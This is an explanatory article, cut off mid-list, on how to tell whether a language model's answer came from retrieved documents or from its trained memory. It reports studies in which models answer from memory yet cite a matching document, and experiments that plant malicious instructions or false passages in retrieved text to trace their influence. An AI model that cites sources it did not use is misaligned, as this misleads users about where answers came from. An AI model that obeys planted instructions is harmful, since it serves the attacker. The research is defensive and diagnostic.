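# How Language Models Can Explain Which Source Drove an Answer, and What That Offers Developers and Users

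## What does it mean for a source to drive an answer?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its weights, also called parameters, are billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts these weights until the model gets better at predicting a huge body of writing, and the weights come to hold a good deal of factual information as a result. If a user asks "What is the capital of Germany?" and provides no other text, the model will almost certainly answer "Berlin", because the training text linked the two names many times. What a model learned in training and holds in its weights is its *parametric knowledge*, or memory. Researchers call answering from memory alone closed-book.

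The same model can also answer open-book, using text supplied with the question. If a paragraph about Germany appears above the question, the model computes its reply from both. Information in the prompt, the text the model receives when it answers, is called *contextual knowledge*. It doesn't change the model's weights, so if the paragraph is deleted, the model can't use it for the next reply.

### How documents get into the prompt

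Few users paste in their own paragraphs. A system usually fetches them, in a design that owes its name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). It runs in three steps, which Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, set out:

1. A retriever searches an indexed collection of documents, the datastore, for text relevant to the question.
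2. The system joins the text it found to the question, making one longer prompt.
3. The model generates an answer from the whole prompt.

A model that answers a question *x* from its weights θ alone computes the answer *y* = *f*(θ, *x*). With retrieved text *z*, it computes *y* = *f*(θ, *x*, *z*). Retrieval adds a source without removing the weights, so a model with the right document in its prompt may still answer from memory. Retrieval is still useful because people can read the datastore, and can correct or replace it more easily than they can edit the weights. The 2020 paper showed that replacing the datastore with a newer one updates what the system can answer as the world changes.

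The prompts of current assistants hold much more than retrieved passages. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists system instructions, tools, external data, the message history, and notes that the assistant saved earlier and now reads back. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) adds tool results and the model's own reasoning, which both accumulate during a task. Because some of this text comes from the model itself, the boundary between the two kinds of knowledge is a little odd. If a model writes "capital: Berlin" in its notes from memory on Monday and reads the note on Tuesday, the information is contextual on Tuesday. The terms describe where the information was when the model answered, and finding its original source would mean tracing it further back.

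A single reply can draw on both the supplied text and the model's parametric memory. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) classified each sentence in a reply as contextual if it derived directly from the supplied text and as parametric if the text did not entail it. This is a workable way to find material the documents lack, but it is weaker evidence that the documents drove the rest of the reply. If the documents name Germany's capital, "Berlin" will look contextual even if the model would have produced it without them.

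### Supporting an answer and causing it

That sorting rule suffers from a confusion that runs through the whole subject. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) traced the confusion to two research communities using "attribution" for different things. People who work on citations mean finding a source that supports the output, while people who work on training data mean finding the source that made the model produce it.

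The first is *corroborative attribution*. A source corroborates a piece of output if it contains the same words or a valid paraphrase, or if the output follows logically from it. It doesn't matter which model produced the output or how, so an atlas corroborates the answer "Berlin" even if no model ever processed that atlas.

The second, *contributive attribution*, depends entirely on the model. Worledge and colleagues define it by how the output would have differed if the model had trained without the source. Their formal definition covers only training documents, but an appendix extends it to sources in the prompt, where the comparison is with what the model would have produced without the source in its input. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use the term more coarsely, to mean identifying whether the context or the model's weights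 were the dominant source of an answer.

We have to decide what counts as a different output. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) offers one option, the log-probability of the original response given the altered prompt. Worledge and colleagues prefer to compare content, because the log-probability can change even when the meaning doesn't. Suppose removing a document changes the response from "Berlin" to "The German capital is Berlin". The probability of the original wording may have changed a lot, but the claim is the same. If the response changes to "Bonn" instead, the document contributed by both measures.

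Citations are where the two ideas get tangled. A reader who sees a reference after "Berlin" will naturally take it both as backing for the answer and as the place the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, pull these apart. *Citation correctness* means that the cited document supports the statement. *Citation faithfulness* requires three things:

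- the document was among those the system retrieved as context;
- it supports the statement;
- it had a causal effect on the statement.

(Some earlier work used "answer faithfulness" for what is here called correctness, so the word needs watching in older papers.) With the answer "Berlin" and a single cited document, four cases are possible:

| Cited document | Did the model use it? | Does it support the answer? | The citation is |
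|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | Yes | Yes | Correct and faithful |
| "Berlin has the best night-life" | Yes, the name tipped the model towards "Berlin" | No | Incorrect, so unfaithful too |
| "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | No, the answer came from memory | Yes | Correct but unfaithful |
| "Berlin has the best night-life" | No | No | Incorrect and unfaithful |

A user who opens the cited page can tell the capital-city document from the night-life one, but can't tell by reading them whether the model used either. Wallat and colleagues ran experiments to look for cases where a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that fits, which they call post-rationalization.

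By the three-part definition, a citation to the night-life document that the model did use is unfaithful, because the document supports nothing in the answer. The citation still correctly identifies a cause of the answer, which someone investigating why a system misbehaves would want to know. This definition of faithfulness requires a source to both contribute to the answer and corroborate it, a stricter standard than contribution alone.

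### The counterfactual test

All of this depends on what "causal" means. The usual account goes back to David Hume and, in its modern form, to the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes Lewis: "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". On this account, a source drives an answer if the answer would have differed had the source differed.

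If a weak model answers "Bonn" when asked for the German capital without any documents, and "Berlin" once the right document is in the prompt, the document drove the second answer. If a stronger model answers "Berlin" with only the night-life page in its prompt, and gives the same answer without the page, the page did not drive the answer and memory presumably did.

The word "presumably" is needed because the test is much harder to run on memory than on a document. Removing a document takes only one more query, but removing the weights leaves no model at all, and a model needs weights even to copy an answer straight from a document. Testing memory requires a comparison with a model of the same general ability that never learned this particular fact, which in principle means training again without every text that conveys it. Most of the direct evidence therefore concerns documents, and the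 role of memory is inferred from what the documents don't explain.

Language models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so whether the output would have differed without a source may not be a yes-or-no question. Lewis allowed for chance by saying that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. By this definition, a document that raises the probability of "Berlin" from 40 to 95 percent drives the answer, even though the model might have answered "Berlin" without the document.

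More than one source can drive an answer. Suppose a document describes Germany's capital only as the city where the Brandenburg Gate stands, and the model hasn't stored which city is the capital but has stored that the Gate is in Berlin. Removing either the document or the stored fact would stop the model from answering "Berlin", so both count as driving the answer under the test.

### When both sources give the same answer

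The simple test, which checks whether the answer changes when a source is removed, works poorly in the most common case, where the document and the model's memory agree. Suppose a document in the prompt contains "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model already knows this. Without the document, the model would still answer "Berlin" from memory. If it had never learned the fact, it would still answer "Berlin" from the document. By this test, neither source drove the answer, even though the answer must have come from somewhere.

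An answer is *overdetermined* when the context and the weights would each have produced it alone. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) notes that in a retrieval system, a retrieved document and parametric knowledge may both support the same answer. This is probably common, because a widely documented fact is easy for a retriever to find and also likely to have been in the training text.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) explain in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that methods that score a passage by removing it can give a supporting passage almost no credit, because the model can still answer from memory. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the passage was irrelevant or its content was already in the model's weights. They call a passage *necessary* if removing it makes the answer wrong, and *sufficient* if it lets the model recover the right answer without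 the rest of the context. By these definitions, the Berlin sentence is sufficient but not necessary.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, describes a scheme that allows for this. It compares the answer from two inputs together with the answer from each alone. If only one input reproduces the joint answer, that input was decisive. If each does, either sufficed, and if neither does, the model needed both. When the two sources are a document and the model's memory, "either sufficed" is the right label for Berlin, and it is more honest than naming one source. The scheme doesn't fit this case perfectly, because memory can't be turned off to test the document alone.

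Even when either source would have been enough, there is sometimes a fact about which one produced the answer. In a standard example of what philosophers call preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have, so her throw caused the breakage. Similarly, a model might take its answer from the document, even though its memory would have supplied the same answer. But the two might instead both push towards "Berlin" at once, like two bullets striking together, and Lewis thought people's judgements about such symmetrical cases were too unclear to test a theory on. The user would see the same reply in both situations. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in one of their conditions for a faithful citation, which says that if someone alters the relevant information in the document, the model should either give a different statement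 or arrive at its statement by a different process. Only a look inside the model could confirm that the process had changed.

We can also change the document instead of deleting it. Lewis's later theory of causation is based on whether altering a cause alters the effect. In his example, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance because of the major, whom they obey over the sergeant. If the major had shouted something else, they would have done something else, while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Similarly, we could edit the page to read "The capital of Germany is Bonn". If the model now answers "Bonn", the document appears to have driven the original answer, as the major's order drove the advance.

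This evidence is useful, but it doesn't settle the original case. The edit creates a new knowledge conflict, where context and weights support different answers. Brink and colleagues object to methods built on such conflicts because these methods mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolves a disagreement. Soldiers follow a known rule about rank, but a model might defer to a document that contradicts its memory and make little use of one that agrees with it.

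Another response is to treat causation as a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election won 11–0. No single vote made a difference, yet the votes together elected the winner. They assign each cause a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on that cause. Five other voters would have to switch before one vote became critical, so each of the eleven gets 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner gets 1. In the Berlin example, one document and the model's memory are each sufficient, so removing either makes the answer depend on the other, and each gets 1/2. With two more documents containing the same sentence, each source gets 1/4, which fits the intuition that each now matters less.

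The fractions, however, depend on how much one knows about the mechanism. If a description of the rock-throwing records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy both count as causes, with 1/2 each. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy keeps her 1/2 and Billy drops to 0. Similarly, an even split between document and memory is reasonable for someone who knows only that both were available, but knowledge of the model's internals could overturn it. If the internals showed that both had acted together, the split would stand, and there would be no further fact about which one drove the answer. Numerical tests for overdetermined answers therefore can't always single out one source.

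### A source can be real and the answer wrong

A source can drive an answer under all of these definitions and the answer can still be false. Suppose the datastore contains a 1985 handbook with the line "The capital of the Federal Republic of Germany is Bonn". The model reads it, answers "Bonn" and cites the handbook. The citation is correct and faithful, because the handbook was in the context, supports the answer and caused it, but the answer is decades out of date. A model can also give a true answer with a worthless citation, for example by producing "Berlin" from memory and citing the night-life page.

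Brink and colleagues make the same distinction. For them, attribution concerns whether the model relied on the source the user intended, and they found that answering from the right source did not guarantee a right answer. We also can't tell from a wrong answer alone which source the model used. "Bonn" could come from the handbook, or from old training text that the model relied on instead of a sound, up-to-date document. Replacing the handbook would fix the error only in the first case.

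## Why should a model be able to say which source it used?

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained a model to separate the two kinds of knowledge, hoping to help people debug its answers and decide whether to trust them. Later writers have added other reasons, and there are now four arguments of unequal strength, about repair, checking, hidden faults and accountability. All four support knowing which source a model used, whether the model states it or a tool finds it by examining the model.

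### Repairing a wrong answer

Suppose a company's assistant tells a customer that the capital of Germany is Bonn. At least four faults could lie behind this:

- The datastore holds the 1985 handbook, and the model followed it.
- The retriever missed the current page, so the model fell back on old training text.
- The current page was in the prompt, but the model answered from memory anyway.
- The current page was in the prompt, and the model misread it.

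The customer sees "Bonn" each time, but a better retriever would fix only the second fault. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends measuring first whether the system found the right evidence and then whether the answer stuck to it. Otherwise a team may blame its documents when the model failed to use them. Brink and colleagues think this mistake is easy to make, because errors in retrieval systems often arise when the model ignores good documents.

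*TrustMargin* (2026) gives teams a reason not to skip the diagnosis and make the model always prefer its documents. It compares a model's answer without documents to the same model's answer with retrieved passages. Picking the better of the two for each question would do far better than always using either one, so any fixed preference loses some good answers. But the paper's own method also slightly weakens the repair argument. It scores how well the passages support the answer that used them and falls back on the answer without documents if the score is too low, so it can correct some errors without anyone finding out what caused them.

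Knowing the source also only narrows the search for the fault. Brink and colleagues found that answering from the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70 percent, so the source is worth checking. But knowing the source doesn't distinguish the first fault from the fourth, because the model used a document in both cases.

### Checking an answer and knowing its age

If "Bonn" came from the handbook, a reader can open the handbook and see that it dates from 1985. If it came from the weights, the reader has no document to check and knows only that the model learned it from texts written before training ended, possibly over many decades. Asai and colleagues add that answers from memory are often long, assertive and plausible, which makes them hard to fact-check without some indication of their source.

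Once readers know the source of an answer, they can decide which questions to ask. If the source is a document, they can ask who wrote it, when, and whether it is still in force. If it is the model's memory, the main question is whether the fact could have changed since training. Unlike the boiling point of water, the name of the US president could have changed, as Aharoni and colleagues point out.

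This argument is weaker than it seems, because a reader can also look up an answer the model gave from memory. Without a source, the reader lacks a starting point, but this matters little for a well-known fact. A document's date can also mislead, since a page published this morning may repeat a figure from ten years ago.

The argument for naming sources is much stronger when users can't check an answer elsewhere. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people recall events from their own lives. If it tells a user what someone said in their kitchen last week, no outside reference can confirm it, and the user may not remember, which is why they need the assistant. The designers therefore link every stored record to its origin. They also measure how often the assistant correctly declines to answer, because a plausible invention would distort what the user believes about their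 own past.

### Right answers that later go wrong

Suppose a shop has offered refunds within 30 days for years, and its policy was in the model's training text. A customer asks about refunds, and the assistant answers "30 days" and cites the policy page. The answer is correct and the page supports it, but the model took it from memory. The shop then changes the page to 14 days, but the assistant still answers "30 days" and cites the page. The model was already answering from memory before the change, but comparing its answer with the old page would not have revealed this.

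Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this kind of change. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the answer as contextual if the model gave the new value and parametric if it repeated the old one. Across six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of classifiable answers were parametric. Within one model family, the rate rose with size, from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 13.3 percent for the largest. In the four models that cited regularly, 89 to 100 percent of parametric answers still included a citation, although the edit had removed the old value from every passage.

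The problem looks worse when the edits are larger. When the researchers moved a date by two to five years, the two models they tested this way kept the old value 4.6 and 8.5 percent of the time. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3 and 17.6 percent. Real revisions are usually closer to the small edits, so the lower rates are probably the better guide for the shop. It's also not obvious that a model is wrong to reject a date that is off by 150 years.

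Like any test that edits a document, this one creates a knowledge conflict, so it can't show where the original answer came from. That matters less for the shop, which wants to know how often answers will fail to reflect a changed page. The experiment measures that directly.

### Answering for what a system tells people

An organization that offers a system to the public may later have to show what an answer was based on. Brink and colleagues introduce their work with a dispute over an airline chatbot, described in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

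Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt paid full price for flights in both directions and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim. A representative later pointed to the link and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

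Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected both arguments. Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers also reasoned that customers had no way to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

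The public record does not show which source produced the chatbot's answer. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. The law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that it may have been a rule-based program with pre-written replies. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that Air Canada developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. If that is right, the case did not involve a language model and can't serve as an example of one going wrong.

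Knowing the source would probably not have changed the result, because Rivers' reasoning didn't depend on how the chatbot worked. But it would have changed how the error was fixed. If an employee wrote the wrong script, someone has to rewrite it, and if the program drew on an out-of-date policy page, someone has to remove the page. If a language model answered from memory, those fixes might not have helped.

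The source could also affect who ultimately pays. Lawyers who spoke to National Magazine said that a company in Air Canada's position that had bought its AI product from a developer might bring the developer into the case, and that the developer might then blame how the company had set it up. Evidence that a false rule came from the company's own documents would presumably help the developer, while evidence that it came from the model's weights would help the company. Canadian courts had not yet decided a case like that.

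*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret their output. When an organization uses that output to make a decision that seriously affects someone, *Article 86* gives that person the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article mentions source attribution, though explaining the main elements of a decision might sometimes require it. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under the product laws in Annex I. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only Annex III systems, whose high-risk classification doesn't start until December 2027.

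A chatbot that answers questions about fares would probably not count as high-risk. The duty that applies to it is in Article 50, which has been in force since August 2026. The European Commission summarizes this duty as making sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

### Isn't a supporting document enough?

Moffatt could have discovered the error by opening the link, without knowing what caused the reply. This suggests an objection to asking which source a model used. The answer "Berlin" is true or false regardless of how a model arrived at it. A reader who has a reliable page that supports the answer has a good reason to believe it, and learning that the model never used the page does not weaken that reason. Anyone can check whether a page supports an answer, whichever model gave it, while finding what caused the answer usually takes extra queries or access to the model's internals.

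Acting on a poor guess about the cause can also make things worse. Abbas and colleagues worked out when a system should flag answers that it suspects came from memory. If a false flag does 1 unit of harm, a missed case does *c* units, and a share *p* of flags are right, then each flag prevents *pc* − (1 − *p*) units of harm on average. Flagging therefore helps only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half the flags must be right. The share of the detector's flags that were right never exceeded 45 percent, so flagging made all six models less accurate about where their answers came from. If a missed case is three times as harmful as a false flag, the threshold falls to a quarter, and flagging helped three of the six models.

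For many everyday questions, a cited page that supports the answer is enough. This holds when the claim is simple, the page is short and the reader will open it. Someone checking a museum's opening hours can confirm them on the page and doesn't need to know which source led the model to its answer.

For the shop with the new refund policy, however, checking today's answer against today's page doesn't show whether the answer will change when the page does. If the page changes and the answer doesn't, a customer who opens the page will see the mismatch, but automatic checks may miss it. Abbas and colleagues tested programs that judge whether a text supports a claim, and these did no better than chance at telling remembered answers from the rest. They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That can't fully explain the result, because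 the passages had been edited and none of them contained the remembered value. The programs missed a contradiction in the text they were given, which is at least partly a weakness of the programs, and a careful human reader should do better.

Support from a source is also worth less when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a drug doesn't work and twenty independent trials have tested it, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding that it works. The chance that at least one trial gets it wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A model that answers "yes, it works" from memory and then looks for a matching trial will therefore often find one. That trial does support the answer, but it is weak evidence that the drug works, because the model chose it for agreeing. To judge the answer, the reader needs to know whether the other trials influenced it. Knowing only that the model used "the documents"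 isn't enough, since it could have used one trial and ignored the other nineteen.

Auditors have another reason to care about what caused an answer, because they are often testing the system rather than a single answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that when retrieved documents overlap with the training text, a model can answer entirely from memory and still appear to be using the documents. Suppose a bank tests its assistant on published regulations, finds that every answer matches the cited rule, and then uses it on confidential internal rules that no model has seen in training. The assistant might have answered the test questions from memory, which would not help it with the internal rules. The bank has to test directly whether the assistant uses what it retrieves, for example with documents whose contents the model could not already know.

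## Can the source be found by changing what the model reads?

Anyone who can edit a prompt can test where an answer came from without looking inside the model. They can ask the question closed-book, remove a document and ask again, or replace the answer in the document with a false one and see which version the model gives. Suppose an assistant has answered "Berlin" with the capital-city page in its prompt:

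| Test | New answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask closed-book | "Berlin" | Memory could have produced the answer, but may not have |
| Ask closed-book | Something else | The model probably needed the documents |
| Remove the page | "Berlin" | The page was irrelevant, or memory or another document could replace it |
| Remove the page | Something else | The page was necessary |
| Change "Berlin" to "Bonn" on the page | "Berlin" | Memory overrode the page, or the true answer is still somewhere in the prompt |
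| Change "Berlin" to "Bonn" on the page | "Bonn" | The model follows the page when page and memory conflict |

Replies can vary from run to run, so the tester has to run each version several times or make the model always choose its most likely next word.

If a model can produce a fact without documents, that is weak evidence that it answered from memory when it had them. Abbas and colleagues looked at 220 answers whose key value one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, could also produce without documents. When they put a false value in the passages, the model followed the passages in 191 cases and repeated the original value in only 29. Failing to produce a fact without documents also doesn't quite prove that the fact is missing from the model's memory. Among 205 values that the model couldn't produce without documents, it still gave the original value 6 times after the edit, perhaps because the rest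 of the passage helped it recall the fact.

Removal has a different weakness, which is that a document can repeat a fact. A report may give the same figure in a chart, the text and the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) took questions about long documents and masked the place that a benchmark marks as the source of the answer. When the input also contained a copy of the fact, 76 to 94 percent of correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When the researchers masked every copy they had found, 20 to 53 percent stayed correct. (Each of the four models had only 25 to 32 such questions.) The answers that were still correct could have come from memory, a guess or a copy the researchers had missed.

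To find out whether an answer depends on the documents at all, a tester has to remove every copy of the relevant fact from them. Yuan and colleagues point out that even this test can't show which copy the model read.

### Scoring a passage by removing it

Removing a passage may make an answer less likely without changing it. The *leave-one-out score* captures this. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it as the drop in the log-probability of the model's original response when one passage is missing:

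score(*s*) = log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *s*)

Here *R* is the response, *Q* the question, *C* the full context and *s* the passage. The software feeds the model the original response and records the probability the model assigns to it, so the model doesn't have to write a new answer. Scoring *n* passages takes *n* + 1 runs, one with the full context and one with each passage removed. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which the companies behind the leading closed models generally don't offer.

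Suppose one page gives Leipzig as the location of a company's summer meeting, a fact the model has never learned, and another gives Berlin as Germany's capital, a fact it has learned well.

| Answer | Probability with the page | Probability without it | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leipzig" (not in memory) | 0.97 | 0.03 | ln(0.97/0.03) ≈ 3.5 |
| "Berlin" (in memory) | 0.97 | 0.95 | ln(0.97/0.95) ≈ 0.02 |

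Both pages state the answer outright, but the Leipzig page scores more than 150 times as high. A page about Berlin's night-life might score 0.00 or 0.01, so the capital-city page looks almost as irrelevant. The score is accurate, because removing the capital-city page makes almost no difference. But a low score doesn't mean that the page fails to support the answer or that the model didn't read it.

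Two documents can hide each other's influence in the same way. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that contains a genuine announcement of a television season's release date and a planted instruction to output the same date. Removing either text changes the answer little because the other is enough to produce it, so both get low scores and someone investigating an attack would miss the planted instruction.

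A common remedy is the *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory that averages the effect of adding a passage over every order in which the passages could be added. Suppose two pages both name Leipzig, and the answer has probability 0.03 with neither page and 0.97 with one or both. Leave-one-out gives each page zero, because removing either one alone leaves the probability at 0.97. The Shapley value gives each page 0.47, the average of 0.94 when it is added first and zero when it is added second.

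Shapley values solve the problem of two documents that support the same answer, but not the problem of memory. They always add up to the difference between answering with all the passages and answering with none, so if the model can already answer from memory, there is almost no credit to divide. With two pages that name Berlin, the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.97, and each page gets 0.01. Chockler and Halpern's measure could split the credit for Berlin evenly between document and memory only because it treated memory as something that could also change, whereas in these tests the model's memory is present in every run.

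### ContextCite and its relatives

Scoring passages one at a time is slow for a long prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many at once and work out afterwards which ones mattered:

1. Split the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random mask, a list of *d* ones and zeros that keeps each sentence with probability one half.
3. Give the model only the sentences that the mask keeps, and record the probability *p* of its original response.
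4. Convert *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
5. Repeat with new masks, 32 times or more.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the mask: *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*<sub>*d*</sub>*v*<sub>*d*</sub>, where *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was not. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
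7. Read each weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> as the contribution of sentence *i*.

In one of their examples, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and the number of masks needed grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter and only slowly with context length. In the Leipzig example, if one sentence accounted for the whole effect, its weight would be about 7.0 before the penalty shrank it. The Berlin sentence would get about 0.5. The gap is narrower than with leave-one-out, but the sentence that supports the known fact still looks minor.

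ContextCite works well when the model couldn't have answered from memory. The researchers hid malicious instructions in documents and used the method to find which sentence had caused the model's odd response. In three sets of attacks, it ranked the malicious text first 85 to 99 percent of the time. A model is unlikely to produce an attacker's chosen output without the attacker's text, so removing that text has a large effect.

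Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ContextCite will attribute a statement to no part of the context if the statement came from the model's memory. But low scores for every part of the context are ambiguous, as with the Berlin page, and they acknowledge that their linear model may fail when many sources repeat the same information. Their method can also miss indirect influence. If a reply reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may not attribute the age to the context, because the language model could work it out from its own previous sentence.

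Later methods change how they remove text or how they score the effect. AttriBoT estimates leave-one-out scores with less computation. It reuses computation for the text before each removed passage, tests whole paragraphs before testing sentences within the promising ones, and can substitute a smaller model from the same family. Together, these shortcuts can make scoring over 300 times faster. On one dataset, scores from a model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those from a model with 70 billion.

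However, the smaller model is a risky substitute for testing whether the larger model answered from memory. It has probably stored fewer facts, so it may need a page that the larger model doesn't. The page would then get a high score that is accurate only for the smaller model. A high overall correlation between the two models' scores could hide this error, because most sentences in a long context have little effect on either model's answer.

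TracLLM is built for very long contexts. It divides the passages into groups, scores the groups, keeps the best ones, splits those in half, and repeats until only single passages remain. It can score them with Shapley values, but it averages only the largest effects because some passages matter only in combination. For example, "Bob is taller than Charlie" helps show that Alice is taller than Charlie only when "Alice is taller than Bob" is also present. If a service doesn't reveal probabilities, TracLLM can compare the wording of the new output with the old.

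Wang and colleagues tested the methods on questions for which they had planted five false texts, each generally enough on its own to cause a wrong answer. On one dataset, 89 percent of the passages that TracLLM picked were planted, compared with 83 percent for ContextCite and 24 percent for leave-one-out. A much simpler method, giving the model one passage at a time and recording the probability of the answer, reached 87 percent in about 2 seconds instead of 144. It can identify passages that are enough on their own to produce the answer, so it suits this attack but would miss the two sentences about Alice and Bob.

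*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The method needs access to hidden states, the numbers that a model computes internally at each position in a text. It stores the hidden state at each point in the context together with the token that comes next. For a token in the answer, it finds the most similar stored states, takes a vote among their tokens, and calculates each one's Shapley value in the vote. It never runs the language model with a passage missing. The scores explain the vote, which may or may not resemble how the model reached its answer.

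### Replacing the fact

The Berlin page scored only 0.02 when we removed it, which made it look irrelevant. Suppose we instead change "Berlin" to "Bonn" on the page, and the model then gives "Bonn" a probability of 0.90 (another invented number). This shows that the page can control the answer. Removing the page didn't reveal this because the model could still answer from memory. Changing the page does, because the page and the model's memory then support different answers.

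That conflict is new, though, so "Bonn" doesn't show where the first "Berlin" came from. Another "Berlin" would have been ambiguous too, because the model might have relied on the page when it was true and rejected it only because it was now false.

Brink and colleagues avoid the conflict by extensively checking what the model knows, then building examples in which only one source is available. This gives cleaner examples of the model using each source, but leaves out answers that both sources support.

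Small details of the edit can also change the result. Abbas and colleagues at first replaced dates in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029, and a model that read the true year in the title would appear to have used its memory. After they also edited the titles and dropped cases where the question contained the date, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that they attributed to memory fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

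A capable model may also detect the edit. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model Abbas and colleagues tested, with 14 billion parameters, gave the false value but added the true one and a warning that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. The researchers counted these answers as contextual because they included the false value. Excluding them would have raised the largest model's memory rate from 13.3 to 20 percent. Today's leading models are far more capable, so they probably detect more of these edits, which would make their answers harder to classify as either contextual or from memory.

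The style of the false text also affects the result. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The passage made the false answer more likely in all 31 models, raising its probability by a median of 0.19. The same model could therefore seem to rely more on memory or more on context, depending on how fluent and detailed the false text is.

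Replacing familiar names with made-up ones can also make the task harder. *MemoReason* (2026) found that models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned less accurately about documents after this change. Some changed answers may therefore be ordinary mistakes.

Removal and replacement often give different results. Abbas and colleagues used replacement to label answers as remembered or contextual, then checked whether other scores could predict the labels. They measured the chance of correctly telling a random remembered answer from a random contextual one using the score, so guessing gets 0.5. Leave-one-out got between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite got 0.51 on the one model they tested it on.

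A narrower comparison did better, scoring between 0.70 and 0.88. It measured only how much the model's predictions for the disputed word, such as a year, changed when all the documents were removed. But the score fell to 0.65 when the researchers considered only answers that Qwen2.5-7B could also give without documents. They concluded that the comparison mostly measures what a model knows rather than what it used.

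Because the labels come from replacement, these results don't prove that removal was wrong about the original answers.

### Teaching a model the facts first

Most of these experiments have to work out what a model already knew. Trinh and colleagues instead controlled what the models knew by teaching them new facts, and compared attribution scores before and after. They tested the attribution methods ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on the open models Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B.

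The researchers gave the models extra training, called fine-tuning, on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Closed-book accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2 to 76.6 percent for Llama and from 53.8 to 96.8 percent for the smaller Qwen model, so the weights now held much of the material. The researchers then built WMDP-Cyber++, a test set of 1,987 items, each with a question and six text segments. Three segments come from the fine-tuning collection and three from a collection not used in fine-tuning. GPT-4o helped choose relevant segments and joined them into one smooth document, with markers showing where each came from.

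They used four metrics:

- The *base-model context attribution score* uses the model before fine-tuning. It measures how much of the benefit of the full context the top-ranked segments provide alone, and how much of it disappears without them.
- *Cross-model context attribution consistency* measures how similar a method's rankings are before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top ranks.
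- The *attribution preservation score* combines these two, so a method can't do well by giving the same bad ranking twice.
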